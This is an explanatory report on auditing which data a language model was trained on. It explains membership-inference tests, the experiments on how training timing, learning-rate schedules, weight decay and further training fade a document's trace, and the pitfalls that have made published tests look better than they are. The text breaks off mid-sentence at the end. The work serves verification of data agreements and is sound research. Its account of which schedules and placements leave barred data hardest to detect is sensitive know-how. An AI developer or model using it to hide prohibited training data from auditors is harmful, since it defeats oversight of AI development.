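# How data order, dilution, further training and unlearning weaken evidence of what a model was trained on

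## What trace does training data leave, and how does an auditor look for it?

A language model is a program that learns to assign probabilities to text. During training, the developer runs a very large collection of documents through the model in small batches and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, after each batch. Every document changes the weights slightly, which slightly changes the probabilities. Researchers first studied this trace as a privacy leak, but it can also serve as evidence. If a rule or an agreement bars training on certain data and a developer says it complied, an auditor can test the finished model for signs of the barred documents.

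No agreement between states that bars training on particular data appears to be in force as of December 2026. The United States and China settled two other matters this autumn: a channel for AI-related incidents, reported in September (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*), and an understanding that humans stay in charge of major military decisions, reported in November (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a data rule under which countries would agree on knowledge too dangerous for models to have and filter it out of the training data. This would be moderately easy to do and harder to verify.

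Within countries, the question is already practical. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of child sexual abuse material. Developers want to be sure their models never trained on it, but most auditors cannot legally possess the examples they would need to build a test.

### What one training step does

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. To score a document, the auditor takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages:

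L(d) = (1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T)]

Here T is the number of tokens in document d, and each probability is conditional on the earlier tokens. The score is the log-likelihood per token, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text is for that model. A score of −2.3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 10% per token.

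Training pushes this number up. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the log-likelihood fastest, and moves the weights a short distance η that way. If the batch held nothing but document d, with gradient g, the gain in L(d) would be roughly η × |g|². A square cannot be negative, so a small enough step on a document makes that document more probable. Real batches hold hundreds of texts, and for a batch of B texts the gain becomes roughly

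(η/B) × (|g|² + the sum of g·h over the other texts in the batch),

where h is the gradient of each other text. (Modern training methods rescale the gradient, so this is only an approximation.) The |g|² part is there only if the batch contained the document. The sum is there regardless, and it matters a good deal for audits: texts on the same subject tend to pull the weights in similar directions, so training on one paper in a field also raises the probability of its neighbours.

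A single exposure, meaning one occasion on which training uses the document, has little effect. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted documents into a late training stage of the small open model OLMo 2 1B. They measured an average lasting gain of 0.0221 nats per token, or about 2% more probability for each token.

### From a score to a verdict

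Membership inference is the statistical test of whether a given document was in the training data. Documents in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the test as a game. Someone flips a fair coin, draws a member on heads or a non-member on tails, and gives the document to a tester, who has some access to the model and must return a score. After many rounds, one can see how well the scores separate members from non-members.

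The log-likelihood alone is a poor score because it mostly reflects how predictable the text is. A contract in standard legal wording can score high even under a model that never trained on it. The usual correction is to subtract the log-likelihood under a reference model, which is a similar model whose training did not include the document. This removes most of the effect of predictability, so the difference should be near zero if the target model did not train on the document and slightly higher if it did.

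Take an invented case. An auditor suspects that a developer trained on a barred set of laboratory protocols. The auditor has 1,000 protocols of the same kind that the developer certainly did not use, and computes the difference for each. Ten of them come out above 0.060, so a threshold of 0.060 wrongly flags one non-member in a hundred. Then come three suspect documents:

| Document | Target model | Reference model | Difference | Above 0.060? |
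|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A | −2.310 | −2.385 | +0.075 | yes |
| Protocol B | −2.940 | −2.965 | +0.025 | no |
| Protocol C, mostly standard safety wording | −0.620 | −0.628 | +0.008 | no |

Protocol C is by far the most probable text under the target model, but it is also the least suspicious. The auditor flags A. B may well be a member too, because its difference is about the average effect of one exposure, but many non-members score as high by chance.

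Two measures describe how good such a test is. The AUC is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection rate at 1% false positives is the share of members the test catches when the threshold is set to wrongly flag one non-member in a hundred. The AUC covers every threshold, including those that flag too many non-members for an auditor to base an accusation on, so a test with a good AUC can still have a very low detection rate at 1% false positives.

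A weak test on one document can sometimes incriminate a developer but can hardly ever clear one. Suppose the test flags 5% of documents that were in the training data and 1% of those that weren't. A flag then multiplies the odds that a document was used by five, while a pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, which barely changes them. The weight of a flag also depends on what the auditor believed beforehand. If the developer used one in a hundred of the documents under suspicion, only about one flag in twenty is correct.

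Training more reference models helps up to a point. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, so they could compare each document's score with its scores under many models that had seen it and many that had not. This clearly beat guessing, but on models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. Going from 128 reference models to 256 improved it by only 0.2%. Few auditors could afford to train even one full-scale reference model for a frontier model.

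### One document or a whole dataset

An author or a patient wants to know whether a model was trained on one document, while a regulator or a treaty inspector will more often want to know about a dataset. The dataset question is easier to answer because a collection test can pool many documents. If the differences vary from document to document with standard deviation s, their average over m independent documents has a standard deviation of only s/√m, while the average shift caused by training does not shrink.

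Pooling results across documents only reduces noise that is independent between them. If the developer trained on other, permitted papers in the same field instead, the scores of all the suspect papers rise together, and testing more of them makes the auditor more confident in the false conclusion that the model was trained on them.

Whether an auditor can check a rule also depends on how much of the training data it covers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says its methods should be able to check a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about 100%, which a developer could break with a small amount of computing.

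### What the auditor can see

The methods described so far require the model's token probabilities, but an auditor often sees only its answers, as any customer does. The auditor can still give the model the opening of a document and see whether it produces the rest, or ask the same question many times and check whether the answers are suspiciously alike. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists such prompt-based and output-based tests among existing methods. These tests suit text that the model can more or less recite. Detecting a 2% change in token probabilities would take a very large number of sampled answers.

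An auditor who can see token probabilities can do the calculation in the table, and most published tests assume this level of access. Access to the weights is better still, because the auditor can run the model without showing the developer which documents are under suspicion, and can examine gradients or train the model further as part of a test.

The deepest level of access is to the training record, which consists of the data, their order, the settings, and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers disclose this record to a verifier, partly for use between states that do not trust each other's claims. The auditor must then establish whether the record is true, since a developer with something to hide would leave the barred documents out of it. It is unsettled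 which levels of access rival governments would grant each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for more research and testing before anyone can identify arrangements that both sides would accept.

### Why many published tests misled

Checking whether a test works requires documents known to be members and others known not to be. For a finished model, the easy way to get them is by date. WikiMIA, a 2023 benchmark, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Hayes and colleagues note that published tests reached AUCs of around 0.8 on comparison sets of this general kind.

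Das, Zhang and Tramèr trained a simple classifier on which words an article contained, without using the language model at all. According to Wang and colleagues, it identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than the best published test. It could do this because newer articles use different words. A test that does well on such a set may therefore have detected when the text was written rather than whether the model was trained on it.

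Dates are only the most obvious of the differences between members and non-members. Some researchers drop non-members that overlap heavily with the training data, which changes the kind of text that remains in that group. On some sets filtered this way, a word-counting classifier told members from non-members with an AUC of 0.86.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the shuffling that developers already do. They take a checkpoint from partway through the run and count the documents before it as members and the later ones as non-members, so chance alone decides which group a document falls in. On this split, the word-counting classifier fell to 0.505. Six published tests, none of which used a reference model, also fell to about that level, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

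Shi and colleagues instead matched members and non-members for the OLMo 2 models, choosing texts with similar vocabulary and, where they could, similar quality and dates. The best test reached an average AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deliberately mismatched the sets, AUCs changed by up to 0.42. It is hard to tell how much of the 0.68 reflects membership, because matching removes only the differences researchers have thought of. Curated maths problems were far easier to detect than other text, but Banaei and colleagues point out that the sets were not matched on difficulty. When Banaei and colleagues matched difficulty themselves, tests without a reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance.

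Randomised insertion addresses the others. Before training, the experimenter pairs documents of similar source, length and difficulty, then flips a coin to decide which one of each pair goes into the training data. As in a drug trial, the two groups may differ by chance, and the experimenter can calculate how large such differences are likely to be. The only systematic difference is that the model trained on one group, so date, topic and style cannot differ systematically. Related training data also gives both documents in a pair the same general lift, so comparing them cancels most of it.

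That lift can be larger than the effect of insertion. In the OLMo 2 experiment, arXiv papers that were not inserted still gained 0.0421 nats per token because the model had trained on other arXiv papers, while insertion added only 0.0232. An auditor with a near-perfect reference model but no unused arXiv papers for comparison would have seen a strong signal on documents the model had never trained on.

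Randomised insertion shows how far to trust a test, but it requires control over the training run, so it cannot be applied afterwards to somebody else's finished model. To test such a model, the auditor has to find non-members of the same kind as the suspect documents, which may be impossible for barred material. Thaker and colleagues used image classifiers to measure how much this problem weakens detection. When the auditor had no examples from the category in question, a standard reference-model test detected an average of 1.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate, barely better than guessing. A method that predicts a separate threshold for each example detected 3.8%.

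### What weakens a trace

How much of a trace is left for an auditor to find depends on how the developer used the data in training and what they did afterwards. Timing matters, since a document may come early in the run, with nearly all of the training still ahead, or close to the end. Dilution lowers a dataset's share of the training data by adding other data. Further training on other material keeps changing the weights, and today's models go through several more training stages after the main one before developers release them as assistants. Unlearning is a deliberate attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if the developer had never used the chosen data. Developers can have honest reasons for it, such as a person's request to have their data removed. Timing, dilution and further training affect every ordinary run, so a faint trace is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

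## Does data seen early in training leave a weaker trace?

It often does, but less reliably than earlier experiments suggested. Each update after a model trains on a document can disturb what the document left in the weights. Documents from the start of a run are followed by more updates than documents from the end, so we would expect their traces to be fainter in the finished model. Several experiments since 2022 found this. The most closely controlled experiment, from October 2026, found that early documents lost most of their trace but still ended up about as detectable as late ones.

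### The first measurements

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model's memorization of an example when it trains on it is stronger than its forgetting of that example during later training. They defined a training procedure as having forgotten an example if, k training steps after last using it, a test A succeeds at a rate no higher than α. For a membership test on equal numbers of members and non-members, with α set at 50%, an example counts as forgotten once the test does no better than chance.

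Forgetting in this sense depends on the test. A better test might detect an example that counts as forgotten today, even if the model hasn't changed. The definition also applies to single examples, whereas the related term "catastrophic forgetting" often refers to a loss of skill at a whole kind of task. A model can get worse at legal prose in general and still carry a detectable trace of one particular contract.

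To measure forgetting, the researchers trained pairs of models on the same ordinary data, but included some extra examples for one model in each pair. They then continued training both models on ordinary data alone, and periodically checked how well they could use a test to identify which model had received the extra examples.

They added the extras in two ways. The first, POISON, mixes them into the data from the beginning and removes them after a set number of steps. This resembles training for many passes over sensitive data and then fine-tuning on something else. The second, INJECT, trains on ordinary data up to a chosen step, updates the model on the extras, and then returns to ordinary data. This is closer to how developers train large language models, with a single pass over a huge dataset in which most documents appear once.

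The extra examples stayed detectable for a long time in an image classifier trained for 90 passes over ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The researchers injected ten copies of each extra example at pass 50. The test's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that were correct, then stayed very high for several passes and took ten passes, or about 50,000 steps, to fall to roughly 65%.

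For speech and language models the researchers used canaries, which are made-up strings inserted so that a tester can look for them later. They ranked each canary among all the strings of the same format that they could have inserted instead, from the most to the least probable under the model, and computed

canary score = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary).

Jagielski and colleagues call this score "exposure", a word that otherwise means one use of a document in training. Each extra point halves the number of strings someone would have to try before guessing the canary. A canary that the model never trained on typically ranks about halfway down the list of possible strings, which gives a score of about 1.

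Researchers trained a speech-recognition model on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, with some canaries repeated 20 times. When they removed these canaries from the training data at step 50,000, the canaries had a score of 14.0, which put them among the most likely one in 16,000 strings. Ten thousand steps later, the score was 5.6, or about one in 49. After another 40,000 steps, it was roughly 2, just above the level for canaries the model had never trained on.

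The language model had 110 million parameters and made one pass over a large set of web text. During training, it received a single batch of 4,096 canaries made of random tokens, some unique and some repeated up to 100 times. Their score peaked at about 2 and returned to 1 within 10,000 steps.

That last result is the closest to the case an auditor cares about, and it looks discouraging, but the model was tiny and strings of random tokens are a poor substitute for protocols or papers. Repeated examples faded more slowly in all three kinds of model, as did examples that were difficult for the model on ImageNet.

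In the team's ImageNet run, the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, dropped to a tenth of its value at pass 60. Examples injected shortly before the drop faded more slowly than examples injected after it. A single update before the drop moved the weights ten times as far as each update after the drop that could overwrite it.

In the other experiment, the tester knew the whole training set and the exact order of the batches, and so could repeat the training with and without the example in question and see which result matched the model being tested. On a small image classifier, this identified examples from pass 5 with 97% accuracy even after 95 passes, so the weights still differed according to whether the example had been included. A tester who did not know the order of the data could not separate that difference from the others.

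### Language models with text inserted at known times

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built *Hubble*, a family of open language models for studying memorisation. They inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions into ordinary web text, randomly assigning each one to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Six of the models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, differed only in when they received the inserted texts. Four each received them during a different quarter of training, one during the first half, and one during the second half.

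The finished model had not memorised the texts when they appeared only in the first quarter of training. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a comparable model trained on the same texts throughout the run. Checkpoints saved every 2,000 updates showed that, for texts repeated 256 times, the measures of memorisation rose while copies were still appearing, peaked after the last copy, and then declined.

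"Not memorised" here means that the model did not give the text a noticeably higher probability than expected, did not rank it above an alternative, and could not continue it from its opening. Wei and colleagues describe these measures as lower bounds. A membership test with a good reference model can detect much smaller shifts, so the first-quarter result does not rule out an auditor finding a trace.

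The last-quarter result also needs care, because fitting all the copies into a quarter of the run makes them four times as dense. Comparing it with evenly spread text therefore mixes the effect of seeing the copies late with the effect of seeing them close together. Comparing one quarter with another avoids this problem and still shows a clear pattern.

Hayes and colleagues studied timing with a much stronger test. They trained a model of 140 million parameters in one pass over about 7 million texts, and used 128 reference models to estimate how likely the test was to recognise each training text as a member. They plotted this probability against the step at which the model had trained on the text, and found that it tended to be higher for texts from batches near the end of the run.

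But texts from the same batch could differ by more than 15 percentage points, and for many the probability was close to 50%, where a different random seed could flip the verdict. Longer texts also tended to be easier to recognise. So knowing when the model trained on a text helps little in predicting how easily that text can be recognised.

The largest model in this line of work is OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) took a partly trained copy and trained it four times on the questions and answers of four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Its accuracy on those benchmarks rose by an average of 17 percentage points. They then resumed ordinary training for 25,000 updates, 13% of the remaining run, and 87% of the gain disappeared.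 The score was no longer distinguishable from the clean model's on two of the benchmarks, and about 2 points of the gain remained on the other two.

Accuracy is a coarse measure for an auditor's purposes. A question counts as right when the model gives the correct answer the highest probability among the options, so earlier training can leave that answer slightly more probable without changing the score. The 87% that disappeared therefore measures how fast the benefit of seeing the questions wore off, and a membership signal may wear off more slowly. Bordt and colleagues warn against applying their results to privacy, because random strings or uniquely identifying details might fade differently from benchmark questions.

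They ran the same experiment on a version with 1.2 billion parameters. The two models' curves matched closely once they allowed the larger model 5.9 times as many tokens, the ratio of the models' sizes. If that held generally, a trace in a large model would survive more further training than the same trace in a small one. Two models are weak evidence for such a rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that 10 billion tokens of further training would weaken a trace as much in a frontier model as in a small one.

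In a separate experiment with small models, Bordt and colleagues scattered repeated questions at random through the training run and sorted them by their average position. Being in the training data helped least on early questions, as expected. It helped most on questions spread as evenly as possible over the run, more than on those bunched towards the end. This appears to conflict with the Hubble result, where bunching at the end had a larger effect than even spacing, but the two designs differ in how extreme the bunching was, and that may fully explain the discrepancy.

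None of these experiments separates how strong a trace a document used once first left from how much of that trace later faded. Hayes and colleagues compared texts seen at different points in training, but scored them by how the finished model and its reference models behaved. Bordt and colleagues measured how the effect of benchmark questions on OLMo-7B faded, but inserted the questions at only one point. The Hubble checkpoints cover text inserted in different quarters of training, but the published curves are for texts repeated 256 times, so for a quarter of the run new copies were arriving while the effect of earlier ones faded.

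### A training run with a twin

Banaei and colleagues could separate the two because the Allen Institute had published nearly everything about a later model, OLMo 2 1B. That model was first trained on 4 trillion tokens, then went through mid-training, a shorter stage on 50 billion tokens of selected data. The institute released the model from before mid-training, the data for that stage, the random seed that fixes the data's order, and checkpoints along the way. The researchers could therefore rerun mid-training on the same text in the same order, except for the pieces they chose to replace.

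The stage has 23,852 updates. Each uses 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. The researchers replaced 24,081 of the roughly 12.2 million chunks, about 0.2%, with their own documents. They could then compare their model with the institute's original, which had trained on the same data except for those chunks.

The researchers flipped a coin to choose which document to insert from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The documents were mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The researchers spread the insertions over the whole stage except its first and last 1%. The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared just once. For these pairs, they had also removed candidates that shared a passage of 40 words or more with any of the model's earlier or current training data.

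For each pair they calculated

effect = [L(inserted) in the new run − L(inserted) in the twin] − [L(held out) in the new run − L(held out) in the twin],

where L is the log-likelihood per token. The first bracket measures how much more probable the inserted document became in the run that used it. The second does the same for its partner, which neither run used, to cancel the general lift.

This gives the average effect of one exposure mentioned earlier, +0.0221 nats per token at the end of the stage. The effect is almost certainly real, because the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs and the average lies 40 standard deviations from what chance alone would produce. But the effect varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than the average itself. With the twin as reference model, which a real auditor would not have, the plain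 comparison of log-likelihoods reached an AUC of 0.767. With one threshold for all sources, it detected 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

In the finished model, documents inserted earlier show only a slightly smaller effect than those inserted later. Over the first 90% of the stage, each 1,000-update delay in inserting a document increased its final effect by just 0.00036 nats per token. An early document looked nearly as detectable as one inserted about 45 billion tokens later. Someone with only the finished model would probably conclude that a single exposure is never forgotten.

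The checkpoints tell a different story. Banaei and colleagues scored every document at intervals of 1,000 updates, in their own run and in the twin, and lined the documents up by the moment of insertion. Up to that moment the effect stays within 0.0011 nats of zero, which is a useful check that the pairs were well matched. Then it jumps, and then it falls away:

| Updates since insertion | Tokens since insertion | Share of the peak left |
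|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 2–4 billion | 68% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 8–13 billion | 39% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 25–34 billion | 19% |

Both models trained on identical data after the insertion, so the decline happened because the document's effect on the new run faded, not because the twin learned more about the subject.

The trace fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If it had kept shrinking at the rate shown in the first row, less than 3% would have been left after 14,000 updates, instead of 19%. One likely reason is that the learning rate fell steadily throughout the stage, so the updates got smaller.

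All the percentages in the table somewhat overstate the share of the trace that survived. Checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart, so the first reading came an average of 495 updates after the insertion. The true peak, right after the update that used the document, must have been higher than that reading.

### Why early and late documents ended level

So the traces faded, and early ones had the most time to fade, but the finished model showed little sign of it. The explanation lies in the size of the peaks:

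| When the document came | Average peak (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.0177 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.0178 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Documents from the start of the stage made a mark about four times as large as those from the end, but the fraction of it that remained was about a quarter as large, so the remaining marks were almost the same size.

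Both have the same cause. Developers commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of a training stage, which is called annealing, and in this stage it fell in a straight line from about 0.000074 to zero. An early document therefore changed the weights a lot, but roughly 20,000 more updates followed, many of them nearly as large. A late document changed the weights only a little, and the few updates after it were even smaller.

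The measured peaks only roughly match the learning rate. The rate was about ten times higher in the middle of the first window than in the middle of the last, but the peaks differ only by a factor of four. Some of the gap may come from measuring late, because an early trace has already faded more by the next checkpoint. A document's place in the run also determines what other data the model has already trained on, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the learning rate's.

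Both windows in the table end near 0.018, but the average over all documents was 0.0221. If the insertions were spread evenly over the stage, as the researchers intended, documents inserted between the two windows must have ended at about 0.024. So the strongest traces in the finished model came from documents inserted neither very early nor very late. The difference is modest, about a third, but it goes against the idea that the most recent data are always the easiest to detect.

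That idea fails completely at the very end of the run, where the last text left no trace at all. A rounding detail in the schedule brought the learning rate to zero 11 updates before the stage finished, so the model processed about 23 million more tokens without any change to its weights.

In the same experiment, the researchers inserted some arXiv papers four times, either spreading the copies over the stage or packing them into a window covering 1% of it. The average effect was 0.0802 nats per token for the spread copies and 0.0757 for the packed ones. The packed group had only 60 pairs, so this small difference may be due to chance. At least in this run, spacing out the copies did not make the large difference one might expect from Bordt and colleagues' results with small models.

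### What is left of the rule

A document's trace fades as training continues, so traces of data seen early have longer to fade. But how strong a trace is in the finished model also depends on how large it was to begin with, which depends on the learning-rate schedule.

A simplified case makes the difference visible. Suppose a run has 24,000 updates. At the full learning rate, one exposure adds 0.08 nats per token, and every 1,000 further updates remove 7% of whatever trace is there. Suppose too that both numbers shrink in proportion when the learning rate does. One developer keeps the rate constant to the end. Another cuts it to a tenth at update 20,000. The finished models would then show these traces (all the numbers are invented):

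| Document's position | Constant rate | Rate cut to a tenth at update 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First update | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Just before update 20,000 | 0.060 | 0.078 |
| Just after update 20,000 | 0.060 | 0.008 |

The rule that earlier data leaves a weaker trace works well when the learning rate is constant, because every document's trace starts out equally strong and only its age matters. If the rate is suddenly cut tenfold, a document seen just after the cut leaves a trace a tenth as strong as one seen a few updates earlier, and weaker even than one from the first update. Real traces follow the learning rate less neatly, as the OLMo 2 peaks show, but Jagielski and colleagues saw the same kind of break in their ImageNet experiment when the learning rate was cut tenfold.

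The learning rate schedule also helps to explain why the results for the Hubble models differed so much from those for OLMo 2. Hubble's learning rate started at 0.0004 and declined along a curve to 0.00004, so it never came near zero, and text in the last quarter still got updates of a useful size. Early Hubble text was also followed by far more training. A rough way to compare the two runs is to add up the learning rates of all the updates that followed a document, which is reasonable because both runs used about 2.1 million tokens per update. The sum is about 6.0 for text at the end of Hubble's first quarter and about 0.9 for a document at the very start of the OLMo 2 stage. By this crude measure, the Hubble text went through nearly seven times as much overwriting, so it is not surprising that much less of it remained.

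Hayes and colleagues noticed the effect of the learning-rate schedule by accident. They trained two models of 140 million parameters on the same amount of data, one in a complete single-pass run and the other in the first of ten planned passes. After one pass, their test had an AUC of 0.678 on the first model and only 0.573 on the second. They attributed the gap to the very different learning rates. When they deliberately varied the schedule in another experiment, it had only a modest effect on the test.

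For an auditor, the time when a document was used in training and the strength of its trace are poor guides to each other. A weak signal in the finished model does not show that the developer used the data long ago. In the OLMo 2 run, an average effect of 0.018 fitted both the first sixth of the stage and the last sixth. An auditor also should not accept, without further evidence, a claim that some barred documents were included by accident at the start of mid-training and no longer leave a detectable trace. In a run like this one, those documents would have lost about four fifths of their trace and still been as easy to find as documents from the final days.

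Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training to protect privacy. Results from their own models support this advice, but it does not hold for every training schedule.

### How far the results reach

In the OLMo 2 experiment, even the "early" documents came late in training. The first was inserted after the model had trained on 4 trillion tokens, almost 99% of all its training before it became an assistant, so the experiment shows the cancellation only within about the last 1%. The researchers lacked the compute to repeat the main pretraining stage, so they could not test what happens to a document seen in the first weeks, with trillions of tokens still to come. The Hubble runs do cover pretraining from the beginning, and early text left a clearly weaker trace in them, but they stopped at 100 billion tokens and used coarser measures.

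The other gap is model size. The two experiments that compared insertion times most directly both used models of about 1 billion parameters. Bordt and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion, but with one insertion point and benchmark questions only. Frontier models are far larger and train on far more data, and these two differences may have opposite effects on the trace. If the 5.9-fold match between the two OLMo models holds at larger scales, a larger model loses a trace more slowly per token, but it also trains on many more tokens after seeing the data.

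Some features of the OLMo 2 design probably make detection look easier than it would be in a real audit. Every inserted document began at the start of a chunk, as in the later scoring, whereas ordinary documents often begin partway through. The researchers also added the timing analysis after they had fixed their original plan, so it should be repeated on another model, ideally one with a different schedule. Until then, the near-perfect cancellation is best treated as a result from one run, though the peak and decay behind it are more likely to recur in other runs.

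## Why do traces fade?

A trace can shrink, or it can stay the same size but become harder to distinguish from everything else that shaped the weights. Later updates shrink it, and so does weight decay, a routine setting that pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at every step. Randomness in training hides it from anyone who doesn't know how the random choices turned out. With more information about the run, an auditor can find a trace hidden by randomness, but can't recover one that has shrunk to nothing.

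### Later updates push back

Suppose a document leads a model to expect the word "vial" after a certain phrase. Later texts unrelated to the document will often continue the same phrase differently. Training on them changes some of the same weights and makes "vial" less likely again.

To put this more exactly, imagine twin runs that differ only in one exposure and then train on identical texts in an identical order. Let Δ be the gap between their weights along some direction. If both twins made the same updates from then on, Δ would never change. But each update depends on the weights it starts from, and for small gaps

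Δ after an update ≈ (1 − η × c) × Δ before it.

Here η is the learning rate and c is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss on the later texts rises as the weights move away from the best value in that direction. If η × c is 0.001, about 37% of the gap is left after 1,000 updates and almost nothing after 10,000. In a direction where the curvature is a hundred times smaller, 90% is left after 10,000 updates. One document moves the weights in many directions at once, so we expect its trace to fade quickly at first and then slowly. The OLMo 2 checkpoints showed that pattern, although the falling learning rate in that run would also produce it.

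Curvature can also be negative, as it is under a ball balanced on a ridge. The gap then grows, so a tiny early difference can become large.

Bordt and colleagues switched off weight decay to test how much of the fading depends on it. They trained a model of 124 million parameters on benchmark questions repeated up to 144 times, and then on ordinary text. With the usual weight decay, the model's advantage on those questions disappeared after about 12 billion further tokens. Without it, the advantage shrank more slowly, and a small, statistically significant part remained. Later updates can therefore cause most of the fading even without weight decay.

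The trace keeps fading only if the later text is new, though. When the researchers instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the trace shrank for a while and then levelled off above zero. This is probably because training changes a model less once it already predicts the text well, and repeated text keeps changing it in the same directions.

### Weight decay

Most large language models train with an optimiser called AdamW, which does two things at each step. It multiplies every weight by (1 − η × λ), where λ is the weight-decay setting, and then adds the update from the current batch. An old update is therefore multiplied by that factor again at every later step. The share of it left in the weights is the cumulative weight decay:

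share left = (1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × … × (1 − ηₖλ),

where η₁ to ηₖ are the learning rates of the k steps since.

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of what was there. That sounds harmless, but training runs are long:

| Steps since the update | Share left |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 74% |
| 23,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 5% |
| 154,000 | 1% |

The product is very close to e raised to the power of −λ times the sum of the learning rates, so we can calculate it from a run's settings alone. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the learning rates after the start of that stage add up to about 0.9. With a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting, more than 90% of an early update would still have been in the weights at the end of the stage. But early documents kept only 21% of their measured peak, so later updates must have caused most of the fading.

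To compare forgetting with weight decay, Bordt and colleagues continued training their small model with four different weight-decay settings, starting just after it had trained on the repeated questions. The model forgot much faster with stronger decay. They tracked the forgetting over 120 updates at the strongest setting and over 62,500 at a setting of 0.1. In all four cases, the measured trace fell faster than the cumulative weight decay.

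They then assumed that this holds in general and applied the formula to runs too expensive to repeat. For OLMo-7B, updates from the first 40% of training had shrunk to almost nothing by the end, so they concluded that the model had probably forgotten the data behind them. By the same reasoning, Llama 3 405B, a large open model that Meta released in 2024, has probably forgotten the first 10% of its data, if Meta used a decay of 0.1.

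Bordt and colleagues call this analysis heuristic, and an auditor should treat it that way. The evidence for the assumption comes from one small model and one kind of text. The formula also tracks only an update's direct contribution to the weights. Early data change the weights that later batches start from, which affects the updates those batches produce. This indirect influence can last longer than the direct contribution.

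### Randomness hides what is left

Even a trace that survives in the weights may be invisible to someone who sees only the finished model. Jagielski and colleagues proved this for about the simplest learning task there is, estimating an average. The "model" is a point θ, and each training step moves it part of the way towards one example x:

new θ = (1 − 2η) × θ + 2η × x.

Two copies start from the same place. One takes its first step on an example v and the other on the opposite example, −v. Each copy then takes k more steps on fresh random examples from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. An observer sees one finished θ and has to say which copy it is. The theorem states that for any learning rate between 0 and ½,

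D ≤ (2α / k) × vᵀΣ⁻¹v.

D is the Rényi divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here, they are the distributions of the final θ under v and under −v. D is zero when the two are identical, in which case no test can beat guessing. The order α, a number above 1, sets how much weight D gives to rare outcomes that would distinguish v from −v. Σ is the covariance of the random examples, which describes how widely they spread in each direction, and vᵀΣ⁻¹v measures how unusual v is compared with that spread. In one dimension, it is (v/s)², where s is the standard deviation.

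Suppose v lies three standard deviations out, so that vᵀΣ⁻¹v = 9. With α = 2 and k = 100, the divergence is at most 0.36. That number means little by itself, but in this task it can be converted into the accuracy of the best possible test, where 50% is guessing:

| Steps since v | Highest accuracy the theorem allows | Accuracy at a learning rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 80% |
| 100 | 62% | 53% |
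| 1,000 | 54% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 50% |

The middle column is the worst case over all learning rates, which occurs when the rate is close to zero. Nothing then pulls θ back, so the push from v keeps its full size. But k later random pushes of similar size are added to it, and their sum varies about √k times as much as a single push. The last column comes from the exact formula in the proof. It falls much faster because, at an ordinary learning rate, each later example also shrinks the original push, multiplying it by (1 − 2η), as in the twin runs above.

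A trace lasts forever if the random examples don't vary at all in the direction of v, because with no noise in that direction, any difference stays visible, however small. Jagielski and colleagues instead write that "forgetting never happens" if vᵀΣ⁻¹v = 0. This looks like a slip, because the expression is zero only if v is zero. Then v and −v are the same example, the divergence is zero, and there was never anything to detect. The slip does not affect the theorem or its proof.

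The theorem supports the expectation that unusual documents will stay detectable longer in real audits, as difficult photographs did in the ImageNet experiment. But it gives no numbers for language models, and the researchers note that nobody can confirm its Gaussian assumption in practice.

### A guarantee for early data, and what it requires

An older result covers many more learning tasks. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, studied training that makes one pass over n examples and adds random noise to every update. They compared the finished models that result from two datasets differing only in example number t, and proved that the divergence is at most

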